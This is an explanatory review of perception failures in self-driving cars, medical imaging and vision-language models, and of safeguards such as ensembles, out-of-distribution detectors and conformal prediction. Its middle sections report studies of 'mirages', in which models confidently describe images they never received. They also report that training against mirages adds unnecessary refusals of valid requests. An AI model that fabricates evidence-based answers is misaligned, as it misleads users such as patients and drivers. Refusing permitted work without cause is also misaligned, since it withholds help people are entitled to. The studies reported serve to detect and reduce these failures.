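In an earlier fatal crash, the car failed even though its sensors worked. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the car combined data from radar, lidar and a camera.

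The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

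The software changed its classification of her several times, according to investigators' findings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the case.

The reset caused much of the problem. Software calculates an object's speed by comparing its positions over time. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in half a second, enough to show that she is crossing the road. If the software changes her classification from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and discards the old positions, it has only one position left and no evidence of movement. It can therefore treat her as stationary after every such change, even if it never stops detecting her.

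About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around what it took for a stationary object. It abandoned the plan moments later, when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course from its lidar data. By then it was too late for the gentle braking that the design allowed to prevent a crash. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both behaved erratically, and the car was supposed to rely on its human operator. The operator had been looking at a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

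The repeated changes were a useful warning. A system that labels the same object three different ways in a few seconds evidently can't identify it reliably, and it could slow the car for that reason alone. Uber's software acted on the latest label and ignored the earlier ones, so the uncertainty in the data had no effect on the car.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At that point the car was about 80 metres away, and a hard stop from 45 mph takes about 30 metres. These distances make the claim believable, although it comes from the company whose car was at fault.

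The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than the classification error, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, so nothing else in the car could keep the classification error from leading to a death.

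The Tempe crash and the Tesla incidents call for different engineering fixes. In the incidents that concern NHTSA, glare or dust appears to have removed information before it reached the network, so a better classifier might not have helped much. In Tempe, the information was available for more than five seconds, and better software could have used it.

### Two recalls of driverless cars

Recalls of driverless cars often concern scenes that the sensors recorded adequately. In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's sensors had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half blocked their view of the front half. The software kept predicting the bus's motion from the hidden front half, even though the rear half was in plain view and slowing down. Cruise recalled the software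 in 300 cars.

Waymo recalled the software in 444 of its driverless taxis in February 2024, after two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out across two lanes, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go.

In the second Waymo collision, a car repeated an earlier mistake more exactly than a human driver probably would have. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one car misidentifies an object, the next is likely to misidentify it too, however many good sensors each car has.

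Neither recall involved a blinded sensor. Both companies could fix the problem by changing the software, which would have been much harder if the cars had never recorded the bus or the pickup.

### Tests with simulated faults

Crashes are too rare and varied to show which kind of sensor works best in bad conditions. Researchers therefore corrupt recordings from ordinary drives in a controlled way and measure how many objects a network still detects.

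In one of the broadest tests, *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues applied 27 kinds of corruption to three public driving datasets and tested 24 detectors. Some corruptions imitated weather, such as fog and strong sunlight, and others imitated faults, such as missing lidar points or a camera and lidar that were out of sync.

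Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Those that combined a camera with lidar held up better overall. Motion caused the most damaging corruptions for all the detectors, for instance when the software failed to correct a lidar scan for the car's own movement during the scan. This suggests that data with the wrong geometry can do more harm than data degraded by conditions such as fog.

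The results are a reasonable guide to which designs are fragile, but they don't predict crash rates. Digitally added fog only approximates real fog, and the researchers scored detections in recordings, so no car was reacting to what the detectors found. The detectors are also several years old, and newer ones may do better.

### Combining sensors, and what they have in common

Combining the data from several sensors is called fusion. Its appeal is easy to calculate. If a camera misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times, a radar does the same, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million times:

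$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

This assumes that the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, which means it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. The table shows how the choice of braking rule changes the result if each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 empty stretches of road.

| The car brakes if | Misses a real obstacle | Brakes for nothing |
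|---|---|---|
| its only sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| either of two sensors does | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| both of two sensors do | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| at least two of three sensors do | about 1 in 333,000 | about 1 in 333,000 |

Adding a second sensor and requiring both to agree makes the car twice as likely to miss something as it was with one. This gives some support to Musk's argument for removing radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages it had published earlier, in which Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer. A radar that often reports bridges and drain covers as obstacles will make the car brake too much if the software trusts it, and will add little if the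 software learns to discount it.

But Musk conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, though he said no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available. The argument also depends on the weather, because a radar that adds mostly noise on a clear day may be the only sensor with useful data in thick fog. Good fusion software would give it more weight in those conditions.

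Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for everything related to it. Electrek, guessing from the title, thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things that cameras miss. NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The weak point of fusion is the assumption that sensors fail independently. Suppose that, once in 10,000 times, something disables the camera and the radar together. It could be a power fault, ice over the front of the car, or an error in the software that combines their data. If $c$ is the probability of this shared cause and $p$ is the probability that each sensor misses an obstacle for reasons of its own, then

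$$P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1 - c)\,p^2 = 0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000101$$

Both sensors fail together about once in 10,000 times, roughly 100 times as often as independent sensors would. Making each sensor ten times more reliable hardly helps, because $p^2$, the chance that both fail independently, falls to one in 100 million, but the total falls only from 0.000101 to 0.000100. A third sensor with the same weakness would help just as little, so the engineers have to find and remove the shared cause.

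Different types of sensor are useful because they are less likely to fail together. Glare that blinds one forward camera will probably blind the camera next to it, but it doesn't affect radar. Similarly, if a degradation detector uses the same camera images as the driving network, an image that causes an error in one may cause an error in the other.

Engineers knew about this problem long before deep learning, and conventional software fails in the same way. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. Two sensors measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, that sensor sent false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

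MCAS contained no neural network. It applied its rule correctly to a wrong sensor reading, and nothing in that reading showed that the sensor had failed. The second sensor's readings were very different, so comparing the two would have shown that one sensor was wrong, though not which one. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and keeps MCAS switched off if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

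## Models that describe images they were not given

When a camera fails completely, a network gets no information about the road, but some vision-language models will describe the road anyway. Chat assistants use this kind of model to answer written questions about photos, and printed signs misled such models in driving experiments.

In a typical design, one network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. The language model has usually learned from enormous amounts of text before engineers connect it to images. It can therefore produce a typical answer to "What does this chest X-ray show?" even when it receives no X-ray.

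Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Mirage*. A mirage is an answer in which a model describes visual details without having received an image, and neither expresses doubt nor admits that the image is imaginary. Later researchers also use the word for answers about a blank image, or about an image of something else that the model treats as the right one.

A hallucinated structure in an MRI scan is at least based on incomplete measurements of the patient, but a mirage, which describes an image the model was not given, is based on none. A mirage also differs from an open guess, such as "I can't see an image, but most of these X-rays are normal", which shows the user how little evidence supports the answer.

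A mirage can be correct. If an X-ray fails to upload and the model reports a normal heart, the patient's heart may well be normal. The report is then false only in implying that it was based on the X-ray, so checking whether answers are right is a poor way to find mirages.

### Questions sent without pictures

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories ranging from number plates to brain scans, and sent them without the pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each with convincing anatomical details.

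The mirage rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When told to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces used for the main tests, but this advantage disappeared when the message included a note that it had one attachment. Hospital software could easily leave such a note in a message after an upload fails.

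The invented medical findings were biased towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain MRI, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and photo of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the diseases together outnumbered it. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so these results don't show how often a patient would get a false alarm in ordinary use. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the bias comes from the training images, since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

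### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's benchmark score survives without the images:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. This percentage, called the mirage score, overstates how much the models could work out from the text because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, a mirage score of 71%. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting that 20% from both accuracies lowers the score to 57%.

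The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but its counts elsewhere for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA contradict this. The model got 335 of the 1,042 questions right (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points. The counts may come from a different run, but they show that this model relied on the images a good deal.

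In the most extreme test, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it ranked first, ahead of all the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to their answers. The result doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays, since this model was trained specifically on the benchmark's patterns.

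### What happens when a model is told to guess

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this test when the prompt said that the image was missing and told the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five.

Asadi and colleagues think the model works in two ways. It uses obvious clues in the question when told to guess, and also picks up subtler patterns when it answers as if an image were present. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess so they can find and remove questions that don't need the image. Whatever the explanation, this check probably misses some of them.

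But the lower scores don't prove that GPT-5.1 forms an internal picture when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. The extra instruction also told the model to use its knowledge and give a reason, and either of these could have changed its answers. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence inside two open models. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers were nearly the same, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like", because the image had apparently made no difference. They trained probes to predict this label from the model's internal activity. On radiology questions, simple probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used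 only the text of the answers.

Probes that used the change in internal activity when the image was added reached 97% and 96%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image. The labels are also uncertain, because when an X-ray is normal, a model that uses the image correctly may give the same answer as one that doesn't use it.

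Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model builds internally. To test this, researchers would have to alter the model's internal activity and see whether the mirages change.

### Driving questions and a black camera image

The same behaviour could hide a broken camera in a car. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 models on clean images, completely black images and images with 15 kinds of corruption, including camera crashes and lost frames.

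The table shows how often five of the models correctly answered multiple-choice questions about what nearby objects were doing. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clean images.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

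GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model did almost as well on black images as on the real ones. The questions state which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the frame, which is often enough for a reasonable guess. The other three models did much worse on black images.

GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions when the images were replaced with black ones. Another language model graded the answers, partly on the quality of the explanation, so sensible general advice could earn points without any information from the camera.

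An object detector that cannot see the road may return an empty list, but a vision-language model can give an even more reassuring answer, such as "the car ahead is going straight, so keep a safe distance". Such an answer is usually true. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement before Xie and colleagues rebalanced them. A driver who read such answers might notice nothing wrong until something unusual happened on the road.

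The models sometimes acknowledged the problem when the question mentioned it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points when the question named the camera crash. Models given such hints more often replied that they could not tell, which the benchmark counts as a wrong answer. Training a model to maximise this score would therefore discourage the safest response.

These tests used still images and models from 2024 or earlier, and no car acted on the answers. Ordinary software can easily detect a completely black frame, but an old frame or one from the wrong camera is harder to detect.

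### Training models to decline

OpenAI had already tried to train GPT-5 out of this behaviour by removing essential material, such as an image, from some training requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. In a test with the images removed from questions about charts, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. However, GPT-5 later gave Asadi and colleagues a normal report on a chest X-ray that they had never sent.

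Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training leaves room for mirages. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best one that uses it, and the difference is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 95% of the X-rays in a training set show no fracture, and the image is always enough to tell. A model that ignores the images and gives every case a 5% probability of fracture has an average loss of 0.20, compared with zero for a model that reads every image perfectly. If half the X-rays showed fractures and the first model gave every case a 50% probability, the difference would be 0.69. Using the image therefore reduces the training loss only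 slightly when the answer is easy to predict from the question.

Training sets also rarely include questions paired with a missing or wrong image, so nothing in the loss discourages a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues added such pairs. They first trained each model to match questions with the right images, then showed it every training question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response was to decline unless the image was the right one.

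Before training, the ten open models tested produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
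| Right image | Unnecessary refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages for blank images, but it helped much less when, for example, the model received another patient's chest X-ray. If a hospital's software attached the wrong patient's X-ray to one request in 1,000, then by the averages in the table, training would prevent about 131 mirages in a million requests and cause about 122,000 extra refusals. In another model, InternVL3-8B, one training run raised unnecessary refusals to 44.3% and lowered accuracy on valid images from 52.9% to 35.9%.

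The balance between mirages and unnecessary refusals can be adjusted after training. In one of the Qwen runs, changing how readily the trained model declined to answer cut unnecessary refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. The mirage rates are probably overestimates, both before and after training, because people who checked a sample of answers agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's mirage verdicts.

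The improvement depended on the wrong and blank images. In a smaller experiment, the untrained Qwen model had a mirage rate of 44.7%. Further training with only the right images raised the rate to 96.4%. Adding unanswerable questions about valid images still left it at 77.3%, so learning to refuse in general did not teach the model to check whether it had the right image.

### Tests of recent commercial models

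*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When given plain grey images in place of 183 medical images, none of the models reported the disease in question, and all asked for a better image instead.

This is a clear improvement on the earlier results, though the test was easier because its instructions told the models they could ask for a better image, which Asadi and colleagues' questions did not. The test therefore doesn't show what these models do when an upload fails and nobody has given them that option.

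The models did much worse when they were given an image that did not show the disease. Gurram and colleagues used editing software to replace the lesions in 219 images with plausible tissue. The models still reported a finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of these images. To check whether editing alone affected the answers, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each original image and left the lesion intact. Across the originals and these control images, the models were right 82.9% to 88.8% of the time.

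Some of the reports on erased lesions may have been reasonable, because two specialists who examined a sample of 36 erasures judged that the finding was still present in 16. On the other 20, the nine models together still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so imperfect editing doesn't explain all of the reports, although 20 images are a small sample. The wording of the question may also have contributed. For erased bowel polyps, the models reported a finding about twice as often when the question asked about any abnormality as when it asked about a polyp.

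The researchers also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, it was no better than the starting model at telling the frame with a polyp from the one without. A later version, also trained on unedited frames, did better on videos from a hospital outside its training data.

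## Detecting a failure before acting on it

Training a model to decline to answer protects mainly against the kinds of bad input that the training covered. Engineers therefore add separate checks, each meant to catch an error before a car or a doctor acts on it. The table shows whether each check would work for a stop sign with stickers, a small lesion that a network has erased from a scan, and a camera blinded by glare.

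| Safeguard | Stickers on a stop sign | Lesion erased from a scan | Camera blinded by glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks compare answers (ensemble) | Sometimes, but many patterns fool all of them | Not if all of them learned the same prior | Sometimes |
| A detector looks for unfamiliar inputs | Unreliable, because the sign still looks familiar | Unlikely, because the measurement looks normal | Likely for a white image, unlikely for an outdated frame |
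| The system gives a set of possible answers (conformal prediction) | The guarantee does not cover attacks | The guarantee is an average and can fail for rare lesions | Only if the calibration images included similar glare |
| Software compares the output with the raw measurement | No, because the camera recorded the stickers correctly | Not if the lesion lies in the null space | No, because the measurement itself is bad |
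| Testers compare the output with a complete scan | Does not apply | Usually, but only in tests | Does not apply |
| A certified defence covers parts of the image | Gives the right answer for some signs with one small patch | Does not apply | No |
| A different type of sensor checks the first | Radar cannot read signs | A second scan can help | Yes, unless both fail together |
| A person reviews the output | Yes, if the person looks at the sign | Rarely without another scan | Yes, if the warning comes early enough |

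### When a system should decline to answer

A check is useful only if the system does something different when it fails. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing over to a person, when the evidence is too weak. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_w$ and abstaining costs $C_a$. If the network is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_w$, so the system should answer only if

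$$p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_w}$$

If misreading a sign is 50 times as bad as asking the driver to look, the system should answer only when its reading is more than 98% likely to be correct.

The system has no access to $p$, however, so it has to use its own confidence instead. A 98% threshold would have rejected most of the stickered signs in Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory test but accepted most of the adversarial images that Hein and colleagues made. A threshold also can't help when a detector misses a lorry completely, because there is no detection to reject.

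### Why several networks can agree on the same mistake

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The system averages their outputs and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Ensembles did better than temperature scaling on Ovadia and colleagues' distorted photos, so they are a reasonable first choice for blur or fog.

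Their weakness follows from a short piece of algebra. If $M$ networks give the outputs $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with average $\bar f$, and the true value is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which the system can measure. The middle term is the error they share, and nobody can measure it without knowing $y$.

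A scanner that records only the sum of two pixels would record 10 for a patient whose true image is (9, 1), the same as for an image of (5, 5). Five networks trained on images of (5, 5) might output 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for the left pixel. The variance of these outputs is 0.02, but the squared error of their mean is 16. A system that measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree would therefore report low uncertainty about a pixel that is wrong by 4. Adding more networks trained on the same images would not help, because the left pixel in those images is normally about 5.

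In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) also found, in a simple experiment, that the networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. They trained an ensemble to fit a curve that was hard to learn on its left side, where the data contained almost no noise. The networks missed the curve in the same way there, so their disagreement stayed low. The ensemble's separate estimate of the noise in the data was too high, because the networks' shared error looked like noise. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no method of this type can fully represent uncertainty about the model, since none has access to the truth.

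An ensemble could expose an altered road sign if the sticker relies on a quirk of one network. But Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that a sticker large enough for a camera to record usually relies on features that similar networks share, so an ensemble would probably make the same mistake.

Other methods estimate uncertainty for each pixel of a scan. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) describes one that draws thousands of possible images from a statistical model and measures how much each pixel varies between them. On a standard test drawing of a head, the correlation between this variation and the true error was between 0.69 and 0.75, so the variation accounted for roughly half of the differences in error between pixels. The test favoured the method, which assumes that images have a simple structure, because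 the drawing consists of plain ellipses.

Uncertainty maps sometimes mark a hallucination. In an accelerated MRI scan shown in *QUTCC* (2025), two networks added the same kind of false feature, and both assigned high uncertainty to that spot. One example doesn't establish how often this happens. Iagaru and colleagues warn that low variation between a generative model's images can make a false detail look reliable.

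### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can abstain. Many detectors use the classifier's uncertainty. Others measure how far the network's internal description of the image is from its descriptions of the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and a large distance from the training data are only indirect signs that an input is unfamiliar. A blurred photo that could show a stop sign or a yield sign produces high uncertainty, although both categories are familiar. An unknown object that resembles a stop sign may get a confident answer. They argue that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch.

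Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when the task is possible at all. A detector trains only on familiar data and then meets a mixture, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar. Its total error is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its error on unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if some training method gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error as the training data grow, whichever of the allowed kinds of unfamiliar input turns up.

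The first negative result concerns overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable grey blurs. A detector that accepts the blurs misses 20% of the unfamiliar images, and one that rejects them raises a false alarm on 10% of the familiar ones. Misses are weighted by $\alpha$ and false alarms by $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the weighted error is 0.04 for accepting the blurs and 0.08 for rejecting them. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the errors are 0.10 and 0.05. The right choice depends on $\alpha$, which cannot be determined from the training data.

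Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. A finite set of training images always leaves gaps, and nothing in the set shows whether an image in a gap is familiar. For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that the task is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it is of little practical help.

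The results showing that detection is learnable need further assumptions, for example that unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to always work.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, partly because they use a weaker definition of learnable that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples. They confirm that even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar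 input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

The assumption that failures come from unfamiliar inputs fits a blinded camera fairly well, because an all-white image is far from any normal street scene. It doesn't fit a frozen camera, whose outdated frame looks normal. It also fails for adversarial perturbations, because the attacker deliberately looks for an input that produces a wrong answer while staying as close as possible to a familiar image.

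A stickered stop sign may not count as unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues define an unfamiliar input as one from a category that was absent from training, and the sign is still a stop sign. A detector that met this definition perfectly would not reject it.

### A guarantee that depends on similar cases

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any network, even one that is badly calibrated.

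Suppose engineers have 99 labelled photos of road signs that they did not use for training. For each photo, they calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct sign, so a higher score means a worse prediction. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.80. For a new photo, the system lists every sign whose score would be 0.80 or less, that is, every sign the network gives a probability of at least 20%.

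The 90% follows from counting. If the new photo comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls in one of the first 90 places with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the list contains the correct sign. For $N$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the general rule is to take the score in place

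$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90.

A foggy photo might get 55% for "stop" and 30% for "yield". The list would contain both, which signals that the car should be careful. A stop sign with stickers might get 90% for "speed limit 45" and 4% for "stop". The list would then contain only the wrong answer and look more certain than the list for the foggy photo.

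The second result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only photos from the same source as the calibration photos. An attacker's sign does not come from that source. Real fog causes the same problem if the 99 calibration photos were taken in sunshine. If the correct sign scores above 0.80 in half of foggy photos, the list will include the correct sign in only half of them, and nothing in the system's output will show the change.

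Like the expected calibration error, the guarantee is an average, so it can hide failures in small groups even when conditions haven't changed. In medical images, engineers can use the same method to give each pixel a range of values. If fewer than 1% of patients have a lesion at a particular pixel, the 99% ranges could exclude the true value for every one of those patients and still meet the guarantee.

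### Checking scans for false structures

The simplest check on a reconstruction is to run the image through the forward model and compare the result with the scanner's readings. A difference much larger than the noise reveals an error, but a false detail in the null space causes no difference, as in the two-pixel example.

*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) gives this idea a statistical guarantee for CT. From the readings and their expected noise, the method calculates a set of images that contains the true one with a chosen probability. That probability determines how large a mismatch with the readings is allowed. The method then generates several reconstructions and labels any image outside the set a hallucination. But membership depends on how well an image fits the readings, so an image with a false structure in the null space can stay inside the set.

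Detecting those errors takes extra information, such as a complete scan. Kc and colleagues use one in sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation). Their software divides the network's image and the complete scan into small matching patches and breaks each patch down into striped patterns, from broad to fine. For each level of fineness $r$, it calculates the correlation

$$\text{FRC}(r) = \frac{\sum_{q \in r} \hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in r}|\hat f_1(q)|^2 \;\sum_{q \in r}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

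where $\hat f_1(q)$ and $\hat f_2(q)$ are the strengths of pattern $q$ in the two patches, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Broad patterns nearly always match, and the finest ones consist mostly of noise. The software flags a patch if the correlation drops too early, among patterns of medium fineness.

Specialists have to set the threshold for "too early" using examples of known hallucinations. For CT, Kc and colleagues marked false plaques, dents and distortions in five images, then applied the resulting threshold to 12,032 patches from 188 images. The network had learned to sharpen smooth-looking images. The software flagged 451 patches (3.7%) when the test images were also smooth and 787 (6.5%) when they came from a sharper setting. A newer network scored better on standard measures of image quality, but the software flagged more of its patches, 502 for the smooth images and 901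 for the sharper ones.

The comparison between settings is more informative than the percentages. All 188 images came from one patient, as did the five used to set the threshold. A flagged patch is only a possible hallucination, and the paper shows false alarms as well as hallucinations that the software missed in one slice but caught in a neighbouring one. It gives no overall detection rate.

In the MRI test, the software flagged 43 of 196 patches from a neural network and 42 from a conventional method that uses no training images, both at threefold acceleration. Conventional methods can also produce false structures when the scanner collects too little data, though the test's four images are too few for a general comparison.

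The conformal hallucination estimation metric in *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) also needs the true image. It separates an image into textures of different sizes and directions, and uses conformal prediction to give each texture a range of expected values. If the true value lies outside the range, its distance from the range adds to the hallucination score. In sharpened pictures of galaxies, the score picked out false textures from one network, and networks with similar accuracy could have different scores. The tests used pictures of galaxies and everyday photos, so the metric's performance on medical scans is unknown.

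Both methods can help a manufacturer choose between networks before a product goes on sale, but they cannot check a new patient's accelerated scan. They need the complete scan for comparison, and a hospital that had it would not need the accelerated one.

In virtual staining, a network computes what a tissue sample would look like after chemical dyeing. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AQuA, a system that checks these computed images without needing an image of the chemically dyed tissue. One network turns the undyed image into a dyed one, and a second turns it back. AQuA repeats this round trip several times so that small errors build up, and a group of classifiers then evaluates the sequence of images. AQuA classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images correctly.

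These figures depend on what counted as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues labelled an image bad if it came from a network whose training they had stopped early, and good if it came from a fully trained one. Nobody marked false cells in the test images. The results show that AQuA can recognise the output of a poor network, including, in a further test, networks that had memorised too few examples. Whether it would find one invented cell in an otherwise excellent image remains untested, because that image would have been labelled good.

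AQuA also mistakenly accepted a lung image that pathologists rejected because it was made up almost entirely of red blood cells. Such images were rare in its training data, and the same kind of gap can make a reconstruction network hallucinate. Three of the researchers are named as inventors on a patent application for the technology (UCLA Samueli School of Engineering, *AI Watching AI*), so a test by another group is more desirable.

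### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for some images, no patch of a given size can change the model's output. This is stronger evidence than passing a test, because the proof also covers patches that nobody has thought of yet.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies a defence called PatchCleanser to German road signs. The attacker may put one square patch, covering 2.4% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. The defence has 36 larger square masks for blacking out parts of the image, and at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is.

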